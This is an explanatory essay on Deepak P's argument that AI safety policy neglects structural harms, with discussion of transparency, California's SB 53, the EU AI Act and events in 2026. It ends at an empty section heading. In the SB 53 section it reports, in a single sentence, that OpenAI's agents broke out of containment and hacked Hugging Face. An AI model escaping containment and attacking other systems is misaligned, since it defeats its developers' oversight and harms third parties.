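# Deepak P's argument that AI safety is necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic

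## Deepak P and the events the paper responded to

*AI safety: necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* is a three-page article by Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast. It is about the policy agenda that governments and technology companies began to promote in late 2023 under the name of AI safety. Deepak P agrees that artificial intelligence (AI) should be safe, but objects to treating safety as enough. A hiring system can run exactly as its maker intended and still turn away qualified women, and a delivery platform can work without a fault and pay its couriers badly. Deepak P argues that this kind of safety policy does not address such harm and may make matters worse, because a "safe AI" label could make a product that exploits or discriminates seem respectable.

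The article joined a dispute, already several years old, between researchers who studied the harms of existing systems, often under the name of AI ethics, and researchers who worried about more powerful future systems. Open letters and press coverage in 2023 intensified the dispute. Deepak P wrote from the ethics side, having moved into AI ethics from database research.

### From databases to political economy

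Deepak P, who also publishes as Deepak Padmanabhan, trained entirely in computer science. The Indian National Academy of Engineering's *Expert Profile View* page lists a bachelor's degree from Cochin University of Science and Technology in 2004, followed by a master's in 2006 and a doctorate in 2013, both from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Deepak P first worked as a researcher in the information management department of IBM Research India, in Bangalore, before starting an academic career at Queen's University Belfast, as an associate professor there with an adjunct post at IIT Madras.

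Deepak P's early research had little to do with politics. The entry *Deepak P 0001* in DBLP, the standard bibliography of computer science, begins in 2004 with work on web communities and search results, followed by spam filtering. Over the next decade came papers on extracting procedures from call-centre conversations, finding similar items in databases and retrieving answers from discussion forums. Two conference papers from 2007 concern the cost of mobile phone use for people on low incomes and an address book that uses symbols for people who can barely read. These two show some early attention to who a technology serves, though reading a political programme into them would be a stretch.

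Deepak P's first recorded work on fairness is an October 2019 preprint on clustering, the sorting of unlabelled records into groups of similar items. It addressed how to keep those groups balanced on sensitive attributes such as gender or race. Papers on fair outlier detection and other kinds of fair clustering followed in 2020, and by 2022 Deepak P and two colleagues were applying the ideas of the political philosopher John Rawls to a standard clustering method. A survey of AI in elections and a Malayalam book on social and political life in the AI era appeared in 2023. In April 2024, a month after the long version of the safety paper, Deepak P and two co-authors posted a study of the political economy of web search, meaning who owns it, who does the work in it and who takes the profit.

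In *Deepak Padmanabhan*, a profile on the news site The Conversation, Deepak P names "the political economy of AI" as a particular interest. Deepak P now also appears alongside scholars of politics and international relations, as in the programme for *Interdisciplinary Dialogues on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a session at the British International Studies Association's conference. The older technical work continues, and most of the at least 132 papers counted in *Deepak P*, a page in a second bibliography, are about data and text.

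### October to December 2023

In July, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson (2023) noted in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, that the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and was planning a safety summit. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), wrote that the Prime Minister had announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

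On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. Its reporting rule for "dual-use foundation models" is the part closest to what Deepak P means by AI safety. These are broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy. Companies developing them had to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Until officials set other conditions, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until official guidance on testing arrived, companies had to include what their tests had revealed about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

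All of those dangers are visible. But safety and security was only one of eight principles in Biden's order. Another, on equity and civil rights, dealt with discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. A principle on labour opposed uses of AI that worsen job quality or "encourage undue worker surveillance", which is close to Deepak P's later complaint about ride-hailing apps. The order supports the claim that officials used the word "safety" narrowly, but not a broader claim that the American government ignored everything else.

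The British summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. In a press release, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union had agreed a declaration. In the text, published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries first recognised that fairness, transparency, bias mitigation and privacy all needed attention, and called these issues "critically important". They then singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern for "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their agenda for joint work dealt with frontier AI and covered shared evidence about its risks, policies based on that evidence, and tools for safety testing.

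The hosts had deliberately chosen this focus. UK officials wrote in the government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* that they did not mean to minimise bias, discrimination or mass automation, which they said were best dealt with through existing international and domestic processes. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of neglect if those processes had comparable funding and political backing. Deepak P's argument depends a good deal on the suspicion that they did not.

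On the second day, world leaders and company executives met to discuss testing. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Deepak P has guest lists like this in mind when describing the "AI safety hype" as "dominated by governments and corporations". The same day, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution to the collaboration on testing, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The foreword to the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Deepak P's paper quotes, compares the release of ChatGPT to the shock of Sputnik. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Cabinet Office.

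The United States set up a similar institute and an accompanying consortium, as Deepak P recounted soon afterwards in *AI safety*, an opinion piece for the Indian policy site Policy Circle. The American account of safety was wider than the British one. In a speech on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris asked governments to consider "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to communities and to "our most vulnerable populations". Brian Chen, policy director at the research organisation Data & Society, quoted those words two weeks later in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). Many people applauded Harris for bringing up current harms, but Chen was uneasy that the speech still tied policymaking firmly to "safe AI".

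The last of the events was a meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, in New Delhi in December. Anjali Jain (2023) reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that all 29 members agreed to a declaration there. In the official text, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers promised to advance "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", using the same three adjectives as the title of Biden's order. The New Delhi text is still the weakest evidence for Deepak P's reading, because ministers listed unemployment and a lack of transparency and fairness among the risks of AI, and gave a good deal of space to equitable access to computing power and data. GPAI has since entered an "integrated partnership" with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as ministers described it in the Belgrade declaration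 of GPAI (2024).

### What the terms mean

Deepak P begins from the everyday sense of "safe". People can walk down a safe street without fear, and a child cannot choke on a safe toy. By the same reasoning, safe AI is AI that does no manifest harm and poses no risk of it.

Manifest harm is plainly visible harm. If a faulty diagnostic program leads a hospital to give a patient the wrong drug, the harm has a victim, a date and a traceable error. AI safety, in Deepak P's usage, is the policy agenda, centred on preventing such events, that governments and AI companies promoted from late 2023. A typical activity would be testing a chatbot before release to see whether it will help a criminal write malicious software.

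Structural harm is disadvantage that a system imposes on groups or classes of people through its normal operation. Deepak P illustrates it in the Policy Circle piece with an invented ride-hailing app called Suber. Amir books a ride, the app's algorithm picks a driver by reliability rating, and the ride goes well. Alex, a driver whose rating has dropped for reasons outside Alex's control, loses work. Ravi, who gets the job, does most of the work but gives the app a significant part of the earnings. Drivers also work under surveillance and pressure to perform. Amir has no reason to complain, and a tester looking for malfunctions would find none, because ranking drivers and taking a cut of the fare are part of the app's normal operation.

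The boundary between the two kinds of harm is less clear than the definitions suggest. A drop in income is manifest to Alex, who will notice it at once. But neither Alex nor anyone else outside the company can easily see whether the same thing is happening to other drivers, or why.

Deepak P uses "misalignment" to mean an AI system's failure to reflect the ethics and values on which the public broadly agrees. Suppose a video app keeps showing extreme dieting clips to an anxious teenager because they hold the teenager's attention. Most people would think that wrong even if the app performed well by the company's own measure, so the app is misaligned in this sense. The governments at Bletchley wrote instead of "alignment with human intent". The app would meet that standard if the company's managers intended only to hold attention.

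"AI safety" is also the name of a research field that is older than the summit and the institutes. Lazar and Nelson called it a "young research program" in July 2023, and already judged its prevailing technical agenda inadequate. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) treats the field as a discipline, meaning a recognisable community of researchers who study a common subject. Deepak P's paper is about the policy agenda, so pointing out that some safety researchers study bias doesn't answer it. But the field and the policy agenda are connected. As *What Is AI Safety?* points out, where people draw a discipline's boundaries affects which researchers count as experts and take part in political discussion, and a narrow definition of the field can limit who is invited.

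### Three versions of the argument

The Policy Circle piece came first. It must date from after 17 November 2023, because Deepak P mentions OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, that day. The piece already contains much of the later argument, including the limits of a policy aimed at manifest harm, the risk of endorsing exploitative systems "under the guise of being 'safe'", and the worry that large companies would use "Safe AI" labels for competitive advantage while smaller ones struggled to meet the standards. Deepak P took further examples from two books, *Algorithms of Oppression*, on bias in search engines, and *Move Fast and Break Things*, on the treatment of artists and other creators by technology companies.

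The opinion piece doesn't discuss transparency. Deepak P added a discussion of it to the expanded version, posted on the preprint server arXiv on 26 March 2024, along with the complaint that safety thinking had already influenced regulation such as the European Union's AI Act. The discussion of transparency let Deepak P argue not only that safety policy aims at the wrong harms, or at too few of them, but also that it does little to help anyone discover the rest.

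The journal *AI & Society* published the short version in 2024 and then assigned it to an issue dated February 2025, where, as DBLP records, it fills pages 1143 to 1145 of volume 40. Citations therefore give either year. The arXiv text has the fuller reasoning, which comes down to four steps:

1. AI safety, as governments and companies promote it, aims at visible failure.
2. Much of the harm that AI systems do is structural and hard to see.
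3. Safety policy does not require the openness that would expose structural harm.
4. A safety label may therefore shelter the systems that cause it.

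## Why safety is said to be insufficient: hidden harm and missing transparency

Whether safety is enough depends on what "safe" means. Deepak P considers three meanings of the word for software, each more demanding than the last. A system that does structural harm can still meet the first two. It should fail the third, but only if someone can see what the system does.

### Three readings of "safe"

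On the narrowest reading, safe software works as expected. Programmers already know how to pursue this by testing a program and removing bugs (errors in its design, development or operation) until they are confident in it. Deepak P thinks it somewhat naive to call this AI safety, since it only restates the need for ordinary quality control, and he is unsure whether governments use the term this way. One hint that they might is a complaint in the founding document of Britain's AI Safety Institute that "there is no common standard in quality or consistency".

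A stronger reading also requires the software to keep working as expected when someone attacks it, which is the concern of cybersecurity and red teaming. Deepak P has firmer evidence that officials had this reading in mind, because two working groups under the American safety institute were called "red-teaming" and "safety & security".

The third reading is that safe software does nothing undesirable. AI systems now help decide who gets welfare, credit, medical care or a job, so what counts as undesirable depends on public values and not only on the developer's plans. But Deepak P notes that in everyday speech, people call something safe when nothing *visibly* undesirable happens. A policy that uses "safety" in this everyday sense will miss hidden harms.

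### The rejected applicant

Deepak P's main example is a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with gender or race. The paper leaves the details open, but suppose the applicant is a woman and the system marks down anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. The form does not ask for gender, but more women than men have taken time off to raise children.

The system picks people who resemble the company's successful employees, as its developers intended, so it has no bug in the usual sense. Nobody required it to check every factor for a correlation with gender, so no test fails. It has no security flaw either, because nobody has attacked it. Deepak P calls the harm misalignment, since the public broadly agrees that people should not lose out because of their gender.

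The applicant may not even suspect discrimination. To complain, she would normally have to prove it, but the evidence is inside a system that gave her no reasons. If the company told her that the gap in her employment counted against her, she could point out that some groups are more likely to have such gaps. Deepak P concludes that the system can pass as "safe AI" as long as safety policy does not require this kind of openness.

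The claim that this is not a bug depends on what the employer specified, since a bug is a departure from a specification. If the employer had specified that equally qualified women and men should get interviews at similar rates, the same behaviour would fail a test and engineers would call it a bug. Quality control can therefore catch some structural harm, if someone with authority over the specification wants it to.

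### Three kinds of transparency

In Deepak P's account, a company could be open about three things: the system's source code and training data; the objectives built into it, such as efficiency, profit or less waste; and the justification for each decision. In the hiring case, an outside expert could search the code and data for the penalty on career gaps. A statement of objectives would show whether fairness was among them, and the applicant would receive a justification directly.

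The test results that companies had to share under Biden's executive order are not one of these three kinds of transparency, and they went only to the government. Deepak P considers this inadequate for dealing with misalignment. He finds that the safety debates have "hardly gone into" any of the three kinds, although European data protection law arguably attempts the first and the last. A company can therefore meet the demands of safety policy while staying opaque, and has little reason to volunteer for full openness, which costs money and may embarrass it.

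Deepak P anticipates the reply that official documents mention wider values. The British institute's founding document warns that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", and the New Delhi declaration refers to human rights and dignity. He objects that the operational parts of these initiatives contain hardly any steps towards such goals. Comparing a policy's stated goals with its operational steps is a fair way to judge it, and the same test can be applied to later policies.

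### The field and the policy

Deepak P takes the term "misalignment" from a survey of alignment research by Ji and colleagues. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values and intentions, is a central concern of safety research, so it is odd to use "misalignment" for a harm that safety is said to overlook. The oddity disappears if Deepak P is criticizing only the policy agenda. But how much the field covers still matters, because its boundaries affect who gets a say in policy.

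In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give the broadest definition of AI safety, which includes any research "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This covers research on biased software that rejects job applicants as well as research on AI-assisted terrorism. They argue that the two kinds of work belong together partly because the harms can have a common cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are proposing how people should use the term, and they accept that many researchers and organisations in practice reserve it for catastrophes, or for problems that suit engineering methods.

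Published AI safety research is less about catastrophe than its reputation suggests. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, describes a review, carried out with Balint Gyevnár, of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction. The others concentrated on engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy. This work still does little for the rejected applicant, because engineering and cybersecurity correspond to Deepak P's first two readings of "safe". Kasirzadeh wants a wider agenda, including compulsory safeguards wherever AI affects people's rights.

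Official documents also covered more kinds of harm than Deepak P's account suggests. Safety engineers have traditionally worried about harm to health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that in AI the concept of safety now covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice, and give biased hiring algorithms as an example. They point out that a discussion paper for the 2023 summit listed bias, fairness and disruption to labour markets under "societal harms", one of its three categories of risk. The British institute counted "systemic discrimination" as relevant to safety. To maintain that safety policy aims at visible failure, Deepak P has to argue that these words led to little action.

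Some critics would have preferred a narrower concept of safety. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, who complained that the Bletchley declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also taking on discrimination and layoffs. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good on balance, but they warn that a concept covering everything would be useless in practice. Someone who prefers a narrow safety policy can therefore agree with Deepak P that safety is insufficient, but add that no single policy was meant to suffice. To answer them, Deepak P needs evidence that the other policies are missing or that enthusiasm for safety weakens them.

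Listing more harms does not guarantee better remedies. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responded to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just produced for governments. The report covered bias, privacy, labour markets and market concentration, but it concentrated on technical remedies. It also classified bias as a malfunction, as Deepak P declines to do in the hiring case. Dobbe mainly objects that technical safety work equates safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone marginalise a group, while pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they also have live measurements and training. Dobbe therefore treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and software.

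This is close to Deepak P's view that a system can do harm while working normally, but Dobbe wants to repair the idea of safety, while Deepak P considers it too narrow. Even the broad definition of safety has limits, which gives Deepak P some unexpected support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from it questions about power and legitimacy, as well as transparency that people value for its own sake. An applicant may feel entitled to know why she was turned down whether or not the answer prevents any future harm, and if she is right, widening the definition of safety would still not cover everything she is owed.

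### What an explanation can show

Deepak P's paper emphasizes explanations. If the system disclosed that it relied on factors correlated with gender, somebody could catch the harm. But a single explanation is weak evidence of discrimination.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men with similar qualifications apply, and the system invites 40 of the men and 20 of the women to interview. Each rejected applicant gets a letter with an honest reason, such as a gap in employment or too little experience, and every letter may look sensible. Yet men have a 40% chance of an interview and women have a 20% chance, which nobody could learn from one letter. A count of invitations by gender would show the gap without explaining any decision.

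Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021) observed in *On Fairness and Interpretability* that people can judge whether they understand a decision from a single case, but to judge fairness they usually have to examine the process or how decisions are distributed. The three kinds of transparency in Deepak P's later paper on AI safety do not include a count of outcomes by group. An expert with access to the code could produce such a count by running the system on test applications, but a rejected applicant with only a letter could not.

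The 2021 paper has a more careful proposal for what explanations should contain, under the name "interpretability for fairness". It draws on an ethical framework for rationing scarce healthcare, in which those who ration must give reasons that fair-minded people could accept. Deepak P and colleagues turn this into two conditions:

- **Publicity.** The system's makers set out in plain language which fairness values it is meant to achieve. If they trade fairness against something else, such as efficiency, they show by example how much each counts.
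- **From values to decision.** Each decision comes with a simple account of how it follows from those values. Any reasonable person who is willing to cooperate on fair terms should be able to accept it.

They give the example of a system that changes a person's recorded income from $40,000 to $35,000 before processing it further. Under the second condition, the system would have to explain the change as part of a reasonable attempt at fairness. They compare such adjustments to India's affirmative action rules, which set different age limits and numbers of attempts for different groups of candidates. The explanation should not refer to decisions about other identifiable people, to protect their privacy.

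This would serve the rejected applicant much better than a bare reason. The employer would have to say publicly whether it aims to invite women and men at similar rates, and explain her rejection in that light. But Deepak P and colleagues designed the conditions for systems that already seek fairness, and in 2021 they knew of no machine-learning method that met those conditions. The applicant would also have to trust the employer's account unless someone could check the overall results.

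Making a system easy to explain may even make it less fair. Deepak P and colleagues cite a result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that making a simple, easily understood model more complex can make it both fairer and more accurate. A law requiring simple explanations might therefore keep less fair systems in use. Companies may also prefer explanations to fairness, because explanations win users' trust sooner. Where the data are so biased that a system cannot be both fair and easy to explain, the 2021 paper recommends telling people that no ordinary explanation is available and giving them an account of the system's fairness instead. The 2024 argument would be stronger if it included this distinction.

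### Harm in plain sight

The second step in Deepak P's argument claims both that much of the harm is structural and that it is hard to see. The imaginary ride-hailing app Suber, from the Policy Circle piece, shows that harm can be structural without being hard to see. Ravi, the driver who gets the job, can tell how much of the fare the app keeps without access to its source code, and so can anyone who compares the passenger's fare with the driver's pay.

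Full transparency would help some of Suber's drivers more than others. Alex, the driver with the lowered rating, might learn from the code how the app calculates reliability and use that to challenge the rating. Drivers who feel watched could find out what the app records. But Ravi would learn little from a published objective of maximising profit, and a justification for each fare would not raise Ravi's share of it. Drivers would need something like a legal minimum, a union or a rival app with better terms to get a larger share.

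As evidence of low pay on platforms, Deepak P's expanded paper itself cites a 2023 newspaper report about British gig workers earning less than the minimum wage. Reporters and researchers could document this without access to the companies' algorithms. The complaint about transparency therefore fits the rejected applicant's case much better than Ravi's. The stronger objection in Ravi's case is that safety policy does not try to prevent low pay.

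### What California's safety law requires

Deepak P was writing about a presidential order and a set of institutes and declarations. Legislatures have since passed safety laws, which makes the claim about transparency easier to check. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the best test because it relies mainly on transparency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), which calls it the first US law of its kind. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

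The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's order. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, along with summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Set against Deepak P's three kinds of transparency, the law comes out like this:

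| Kind of transparency | Nearest duty in SB 53 | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Code and training data | None, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish | No |
| Objectives the system pursues | Publish the model's intended uses | No; an intended use is not the goal a system optimises |
| Reasons for each decision | Provide a way for people to contact the developer | No |

The core of the claim therefore still holds, but one part is out of date. Deepak P complained that companies had to share test results only with the government, whereas SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a summary. Some information still goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and AGORA's text exempts both these summaries and reports of serious incidents from the state's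 public records law.

The public also learns about only a narrow range of risks. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A hiring system that unfairly turned away 100,000 women would not meet this definition. Even some plainly visible failures fall outside the law's reporting rules. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the state believed the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

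Other states have followed the same model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers compulsory disclosure the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing how they manage risk and public bodies checking those disclosures. So far, the checking is weaker than the disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, and that in September Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification. Better verification would make the disclosures more trustworthy, but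 it would not by itself extend them to hiring or pay.

California has come closer to the third kind of transparency in employment law. The "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have to obtain human corroboration of its output, notify the worker and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. As of mid-September 2026, the legislature had passed the bill, but the governor had not yet signed or vetoed it. The bill supports the British summit hosts' view that other branches of law can deal with everyday harms. But its rules on discipline and dismissal would not help the rejected applicant, because they protect people who already have jobs.

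## Why a safety label might do harm: corporate interests, regulation and neglected problems

Deepak P argues that AI safety suits the companies promoting it, that enthusiasm for it has already weakened European law, and that it may make exploitative systems respectable. This is a more serious charge than saying that safety policy leaves structural harm alone, because governments could deal with that harm through other policies.

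### Who set the agenda

Deepak P observes that governments and corporations drove the enthusiasm for AI safety in late 2023, "with only limited involvement by the academic and scholarly community". Scholars had been working on AI and social good for years. The annual conferences FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society, both started in 2018. EAAMO, on equity and access in algorithms, and GoodIT, on information technology for social good, followed in 2021. The journal *AI & Society* is more than thirty years old.

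The list shows that governments had a field they could consult, but not that they ignored it, because it doesn't identify who advised them and leaves out the academics who work on safety itself.

Other critics had already raised similar suspicions. Lazar and Nelson wrote in July 2023 that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Chen relayed the accusation that people who warn of extinction are distracting the public from their own business interests. Deepak P argues that if the bosses of big technology companies like AI safety, it probably doesn't threaten their dominance. This argument is weak, since executives might also support safety because they fear an accident.

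Events in 2026 offer a better test. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a "voluntary" scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before release. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two such models, Mythos and Fable. The newest, Fable 5, had been out for three days, and both were back by 1 July. Later in June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

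The policy is unlikely to have been designed for the companies' convenience, but the government's motives are in doubt. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were pursuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to the same article, Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments.

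Deepak P could also reply that strict rules can favour large companies. Testing and legal work cost a start-up a much larger share of its income than they cost Google, and a government that approves releases one by one can hold back one firm while letting a rival go ahead. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which cites Politico, some people in the industry began to miss Biden-style regulation. This mildly supports Deepak P, whose paper was about Biden's rules. But if both lenient and strict rules count as proof that safety serves big companies, the claim can't be disproved. Deepak P would have to specify which rules help which firms, for example by predicting that compulsory testing will reduce the number of new competitors.

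The companies also face pressure from outside government. On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, on AI's potential to destroy civilisation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are using warnings that critics in 2023 called a distraction as evidence against the companies. No court has ruled on the suit, and some chief executives favour slowing down, as Swenson (2026) notes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Even so, the suit makes it hard to argue that safety is still a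 project of governments and corporations alone.

The harms at issue are still mostly visible ones. The plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline. The US government's interest in frontier models arose from Mythos's hacking abilities.

Secrecy has got worse since Deepak P complained that companies shared their test results only with the government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. The events of 2026 weaken the claim that safety policy is convenient for companies, but they do not help the rejected applicant.

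### The European AI Act

Deepak P argues that safety talk weakened the European Union's AI Act, citing a change in its wording. In the draft of April 2021, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. It also appeared in "safety component", a part of a product whose failure could endanger someone. In December 2023, a press release announced a deal on a bill "to ensure AI in Europe is safe". "Safe" now described the AI, and Deepak P thinks the safety of people had arguably "taken a backseat". He concludes that enthusiasm for AI safety was already leading regulators to give structural harm a lower priority.

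A press release is poor evidence about a law, and the rest of this one suggests the opposite. The same sentence says that AI must respect "fundamental rights and democracy". The release, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also announces a compulsory assessment of effects on fundamental rights, a right to explanations, and bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work. The phrase "safe AI" was already in use eleven months before the Bletchley summit. The Council of the EU called for "safe AI that respects fundamental rights" in a December 2022 release, which is listed in the references of the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*.

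Lawmakers strengthened individual rights between the first draft of the EU's AI Act and the final text. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission's original proposal had no rights or remedies for people affected by AI systems, but the version that Parliament approved in March 2024 had some. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC takes some of the credit for the right to an explanation.

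That right is in Article 86. It applies when someone uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Tools that analyse CVs are on the high-risk list, so a rejected applicant could ask the employer for an explanation. This is close to the third kind of transparency that Deepak P found missing from the safety debates.

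Article 27 would help her less because ordinary private employers are exempt. It requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring and some insurance pricing.

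In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the main requirements for hiring tools and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The dates below come from the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| Duty | What it offers the rejected applicant | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models, including tests for "systemic risk" | Nothing directly | 2 August 2025 |
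| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | The main elements of the decision against her | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Requirements for makers of high-risk systems | Checks for bias in the hiring tool | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | An assessment, if the employer is a public body or provides public services | 2 December 2027 |

The second row includes the words "on paper" because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed parts. An employer could argue that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Tools on the market before the requirements start can also stay there without meeting them, unless their makers significantly change the design.

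The timetable is better evidence for Deepak P's argument than the press release. The rules closest to what he calls AI safety, which include adversarial testing and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models, started on time, while the rules against biased hiring were delayed. But EU lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and to the cost to companies. They gave no indication that concern about AI safety had displaced concern about discrimination.

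Not every change favoured companies. The new law lets employers and other users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, though it does not require anyone to look for bias. Without such data, an employer may be unable to tell whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently.

### Exploitation under a "safe" label

Finally, Deepak P argues that harmful AI could flourish under a safe label. His examples are discriminatory insurance pricing, low pay set by algorithms that gig platforms tune for profit, and racist predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. He calls all three "intentionally harmful". That description fits a platform that deliberately holds down pay, but it fits poorly with his own hiring example, in which nobody had instructed the system to discriminate.

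Deepak P's examples are evidence of harm, but he names no case in which a safety label protected a harmful system. The policing and gig-work reports he cites predate the Bletchley summit. His wording is conditional ("could be fomented under the label of 'safe AI'"), so the charge is best read as a prediction. It would be confirmed if, for example, an insurer answered a discrimination complaint with a safety certificate and a regulator dropped the case because of it.

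So far, official safety testing has mostly covered AI models rather than specific uses of AI. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily offered their models for US government testing since 2024. These tests don't cover a police force's crime forecasts or a platform's pay formula. A vendor could build a discriminatory product on a tested model and advertise the test, which would give the product the kind of veneer Deepak P describes.

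The EU's AI Act could produce a more direct case from December 2027, when makers of hiring tools will have to show that their products conform to it, including its requirements on bias. They will assess their own products, because among the listed high-risk uses the Act provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems. A company that had checked its tool carelessly could then point to its conformity whenever an applicant complained.

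Chen takes a historical example of how a safety label might do harm from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. In the 1940s the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a "right to safety" from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence, by the police and prisons, seem legitimate. Reformers modernised police procedure, and the prisons grew. Chen fears that campaigners against harmful AI will likewise end up checking audits and risk assessments, with no means of challenging surveillance or the loss of workers' power.

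This explanation doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith, so it is more persuasive than Deepak P's remarks about the bosses of big tech. But it is an analogy, and procedural rules do not always protect the powerful. For example, if an employer had to publish interview rates for women and men, the applicant's lawyer could use them as evidence.

### Does safety crowd out fairness?

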